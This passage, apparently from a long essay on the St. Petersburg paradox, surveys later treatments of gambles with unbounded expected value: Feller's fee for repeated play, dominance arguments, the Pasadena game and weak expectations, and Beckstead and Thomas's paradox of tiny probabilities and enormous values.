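General accounts often cite the 1960 paper's no-trade argument to explain why nobody sells the game. This is accurate, and the argument still holds under Menger's change of prizes, since Paul would then offer at most about what he owns, while a risk-averse Peter would still have no finite asking price. But the paper's title refers to a different argument. The no-trade argument needs no limits and applies to a single coin toss.

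Yukalov cites Samuelson's 1960 paper for the view that the prizes must have a ceiling because no person or casino has infinite resources. Poisson or Shapley would be a much better source for that view. In his limit argument, Samuelson examines what remains of the paradox when Peter's resources matter less. Elsewhere Yukalov correctly cites both of Samuelson's works for treating the endless game as the limit of a sequence of finite ones.

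Neugebauer uses the paper as proof that smaller stakes do not resolve the paradox, which comes closest to the paper's main argument. The claim is right about the expected payoff and the price counted in units, but not always about the price in money, which goes to 0 in the original game under logarithmic utility as the stakes shrink. With Menger's prizes, the price in money does not go to 0. If each unit is worth a millionth of a dollar, a player with $1,000 would still pay $994 for ten tosses.

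## Later treatments of gambles with unbounded expected value

Samuelson's two variables, the number of tosses and the stake unit, both describe a single play of the game. Other writers have varied the number of plays, the order in which the prizes are summed, or the probability of a prize. The order of the limits matters in most of these cases too, though not always for the same reason.

### Playing the game many times

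When a gamble has a finite expected payoff, the average gain over many plays settles near it, but the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff, so this law cannot be used to set a fee. In 1945 the mathematician William Feller proposed a fee that depends on the number of plays. *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) describes this as the first step towards a mathematically satisfactory solution. If Paul plays N times, he pays log₂ N units per play, which is 10 units for 1,024 plays and about 20 for a million. Feller proved that when N is large, the ratio of Paul's total winnings to his total fee, N log₂ N, is very likely to be close to 1.

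In N plays, the first head comes on toss i about N/2^i times. In 1,024 plays, it should therefore come at least once on each of the first ten tosses, and each of these tosses adds about one unit to the average gain. The first head may well never come later than the tenth toss. A series of 1,024 plays thus behaves roughly like the ten-toss game.

At any fixed fee, Paul's chance of coming out ahead approaches 1 as the number of plays, N, grows. For any fixed N, it approaches 0 as the fee grows. The chance therefore has no double limit. Feller's fee of log₂ N is the boundary between the two results. If Paul always pays 10% less than this, his chance approaches 1 as N grows, and if he always pays 10% more, it approaches 0. Changing the stake unit doesn't affect these results, because it changes the fee and the winnings in the same proportion.

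*The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* points out that Feller's theorem does not settle whom the game favors at exactly this fee. When N is enormous, an extra two units per play are a tiny percentage of log₂ N, but they can decide whether Paul wins or loses. Anders Martin-Löf filled this gap in 1985. *An analysis of two modifications of the Petersburg game* (Martin-Löf, 2001) restates his result that, if N = 2^n, the average gain minus n approaches a fixed probability distribution as n grows. The typical difference between the average gain and Feller's fee therefore doesn't shrink, however long Paul plays.

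At 10 units per play, Paul comes out ahead in about four out of five series of 1,024 plays. He has a 63% chance of winning at least one prize above 1,024 units, which adds at least two units to his average winnings per play. Peter has a 1 in 128 chance of having to pay a prize of at least 262,144 units, which alone would cost him at least 256 units per play.

The limiting distribution also depends on how N goes to infinity. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2016) describes a class of limiting distributions. Which one applies depends on where N lies between two successive powers of 2, so series of 2^n and 1.5 · 2^n plays have different limits.

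Samuelson used the effect of repetition in his 1963 essay about a colleague who refused one favorable bet but would accept a hundred. He observed that whatever price the colleague paid for each St. Petersburg game, the probability of his ending up as far ahead as he liked would approach one as he played more games. Samuelson did not consider this a reason to play, since a person who maximizes expected utility must weigh the size of the improbable losses as well as the chance of a gain. He proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach cannot rationally accept a series of them.

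Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each a hundredth of the size. This divides a risk, whereas taking a hundred full-sized bets adds new risks. In a footnote to this point, he cites his 1960 paper, where he had shown that small enough bets are worth nearly their expected value.

The player with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would pay $10.95 for one St. Petersburg game with a unit of one dollar. If the game is divided in the same way, into a thousand independent games with a unit of a tenth of a cent, he would pay about $21 for all of them. Shrinking the unit alone drives his price to 0, but if the number of games rises as fast as the unit falls, the price goes up, at first by about a dollar each time the unit is halved and the number of games is doubled.

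Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, proved a related result for Pareto distributions, a standard model of very unequal gains and losses. When the expected profit is infinite, spreading an investment more evenly over independent ventures increases the chance of exceeding any given profit above the minimum. Everybody who prefers more money to less, including people who like risk, should therefore diversify. The opposite advice applies to losses. The St. Petersburg game behaves similarly. Two independent games at half the unit have a three in four chance of paying more than 2 units in total, compared with one in two for a single full-sized game, and they are at least as likely as the single game to exceed any other sum. Chen and colleagues cite Samuelson, but for a 1967 paper on diversification.

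### Valuing the endless game through shorter ones

In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover keep the stake unit fixed and vary only the number of tosses. Their argument relies on dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it pays at least as much in every case and more in some. The endless game pays the same as the n-toss game if a head comes within n tosses, and more if it comes later. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the n-toss game is worth n units. The endless game is therefore worth more than n units for every n, so any finite fee is worth paying.

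Samuelson's argument that V/y goes to infinity is similar, but it concerns the prices of finite games, while Hájek and Nover draw a conclusion about the endless game itself. A betting strategy that Martin-Löf discusses shows that a result for finite games need not hold for the endless one. Paul bets one unit on heads at even odds and doubles his stake after each loss. If he can afford only c bets, he wins 1 unit unless all c tosses are tails, in which case he loses 2^c − 1 units. His expected gain is 0 for every c. But with unlimited capital, he wins 1 unit with probability one.

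The values of the finite versions thus approach 0, although the endless version is worth 1. This doesn't refute Hájek and Nover, because dominance only requires the endless version to be worth at least as much as each finite one. In the St. Petersburg game, the values of the finite versions grow without bound, so no finite value for the endless game can meet this requirement.

The standard axioms alone do not imply this conclusion. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms are consistent with any finite value for the St. Petersburg game. Anyone who wants to assign the game a finite value must therefore give up dominance for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which seems a large sacrifice.

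Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, accept the dominance argument but deny that it leads to a price. They imagine a player called Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount. If she pays any finite sum, she underpays. If she gives up something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as a priceless work of art, she overpays, because the game is certain to pay a finite sum. Every possible payment is either too low or too high, so Lin has no buying price. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale does not produce one, because getting any such utility for certain would still be either better or worse than the game.

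Having no finite price for the gamble leads to bad decisions. Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, A, and a stranger in another town offers her $100 to exchange it for ticket B, whose prizes depend on a different coin. The trip costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had won, so she could have avoided the loss by staying at home.

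Given any possible result of B, Lin prefers A, and given any possible result of A, she prefers B. Which ticket looks better depends on which result she considers first, much as an iterated limit can depend on which variable is taken to its limit first. Her preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a finite or infinite list of possibilities, each with positive probability, covers every case without overlap. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility, the principle requires it to be at least as good overall.

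The principle's version for finite lists is central to expected utility theory. It is commonly defended on the grounds that people who violate it can end up with a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another they could have chosen. Russell and Isaacs argue that this defense applies equally to infinite lists. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that rationality does not require choosing dominant options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs answer that the most plausible examples those three give involve infinitely many strategies, each worse than some other, whereas Lin had only a few, and staying at home was not worse than any of them. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the finite version for the usual reasons, but not to those who reject both versions.

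The principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, but it does not quite require bounded utility. If the only outcomes are staying at home, a trip to the park and a trip to the aquarium, someone can consider the aquarium infinitely better than the park and still satisfy the principle.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, found a further problem with unbounded utility. Coherent preferences cannot treat all St. Petersburg gambles with the same prizes and probabilities as equally good. Suppose one St. Petersburg ticket pays G, and two other tickets also depend on a separate coin toss. The second ticket pays 2 on heads and 2G on tails, and the third pays 2G on heads and 2 on tails. All three have the same prizes and probabilities, because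 the original game also gives an even chance of 2 and otherwise a doubled game. Yet the second and third tickets together always pay 2 + 2G, which is 2 units more than twice what the first pays. Paul therefore cannot value all three equally if he also values a pair of tickets at the sum of their separate values.

### Adding gains and losses in a different order

In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, a first head on toss i wins Paul 2^i/i units if i is odd and costs him 2^i/i units if i is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results in the order of the tosses gives

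1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If two losses follow each gain, the same terms give

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + … = ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + … = ½ ln 2

since each gain combines with the loss immediately after it. To reach some other total, say 5, one adds gains until the sum passes 5, then losses until it falls below 5, then gains again, and so on. Neither kind ever runs out, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. The terms also shrink towards 0, so the sum overshoots by less and less.

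This is another double limit. If p is the number of gains in the sum so far and q the number of losses, then for large p and q the sum is close to

ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q)

The sum goes to plus infinity if p goes to infinity first, and to minus infinity if q does. With four losses for every gain, it approaches 0. The product ny similarly depends on the path, but for ny the ratio of the two variables matters.

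The prizes in the St. Petersburg game are all positive, so rearranging them does not change the expected payoff. Each toss adds 1 to it, so the sum reaches 100 once any hundred tosses have been counted, and it never falls. The sum passes every other finite number in the same way, so it is infinite in any order.

Nover and Hájek argued that there is no special reason to sum the Pasadena game's terms in the order of the tosses. In their example, the payment for each outcome is written on a separate card, and rearranging the cards does not change the game. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) replies that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that its problem is giving several conflicting answers. The lack of a single value is a problem even for easy choices. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case and is clearly better, but neither has an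 expected value that would show this.

Easwaran's 2008 paper *Strong and weak expectations* returned to repeated play. If Paul fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, his average gain is almost certain to be close to ln 2, which Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation and proposed as the fair price of a single play. The natural order is special because even a long series of plays will probably not reach the very late tosses. Repetition in effect cuts the game off after a certain toss, and the rare exceptions seldom upset the average because the amounts are divided by i. The St. Petersburg game has no weak expectation because its average gain keeps growing like Feller's fee.

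If Paul can decide when to stop, he can almost certainly make as much profit as he wants, because with probability one his average will at some time exceed any level he chooses. With probability one, it will also fall below any level at some other time.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that the proposal ignores improbable outcomes, and that the choice of which to ignore is arbitrary. In the Pasadena game, the losses from toss 22 onwards have a total probability of less than one in a million, but the expected payoff is infinite without them. It is minus infinity without the gains from toss 21 onwards, whose total probability is also below one in a million. The same problem arises for the average of many plays. However, Sprenger and Heesen prove that if players have bounded utility functions that are continuous and rise with money, the prices they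 would pay for the average of N Pasadena games all approach ln 2 as N increases. Such players may still disagree about the price of a single game.

According to *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, the weak expectation can also be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Some games of this kind have no weak expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one, the Arroyo game, which produces the same series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − …. Its outcome i has a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) and wins or costs i + 1 units, so large amounts are common enough to keep the average payoff from settling near any one value.

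### Smaller probabilities of larger prizes

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of gambles in which the prize grows as its probability shrinks. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces their probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

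The expected number of years is the probability times the prize, and its limit, like that of ny, depends on the path. The product goes to 0 if the prize is fixed and the probability goes to 0, and to infinity if the probability is fixed and the prize grows without bound. On the devil's path the product is 9.99^n after n exchanges, although the person becomes almost certain to get nothing. The St. Petersburg game behaves like this on the path y = 1/√n, where the expected payoff becomes infinite although the chance of winning more than any given sum goes to 0.

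The likeness does not extend to what makes the gamble attractive. Solow's result on small stakes gives no reason to value the devil's tickets by their expected years, because the prizes quickly become enormous. A finite chain of exchanges is enough to produce the paradox, without a limit or an expected value. Each exchange seems clearly worth making, but the last ticket seems clearly worse than the first.

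Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory is *reckless*, *timid* or non-transitive. In a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large good is better than any certain good. In a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this last option. A familiar objection to it is that somebody who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might pay to go back to the first ticket and start again.

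Under expected utility theory, a reckless theory is one with an unbounded utility function. Such a theory need not recommend accepting all of the devil's offers. If utility is logarithmic in the number of extra years, the person should stop after about 1,000 exchanges, with a 37% chance of living another 10^1000 years. If the prizes were larger, the person should continue for longer, just as Menger's faster-growing prizes made the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game infinite even with a logarithmic function. Giving small probabilities less weight doesn't prevent recklessness, as long as every positive probability has some positive weight and utility is unbounded.

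Timidity avoids the final ticket but has strange consequences elsewhere. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the upper limit of value. One fair coin gives somebody either that many years or an hour of misery. Another gives either 10^80 years or an hour and one second of misery. A theory with such a limit can prefer the first coin because of the extra second. A bound on total value also makes the importance of helping people depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies, which nobody here can affect. Ignoring very small probabilities instead of bounding value moves the difficulty to the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives, if it fell just below the threshold, would be no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one.

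Reckless theories face a problem that involves a version of the St. Petersburg game. On such a theory, there is always a prize x₁ such that a ½ chance of it is better than getting some good x₀ for certain, a prize x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than getting x₁ for certain, and so on. These prizes can be combined into one gamble that gives each x_i with probability 1/2^i. By dominance, the gamble is at least as good as its ¼ chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain. The same reasoning applies to every later prize, so the gamble is better than any prize it can give. By the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every prize the other can give, this gamble would be better than itself. A reckless theory must therefore reject either that principle or dominance. The argument does not assume expected utility theory, so rejecting that theory does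 not remove the problem.
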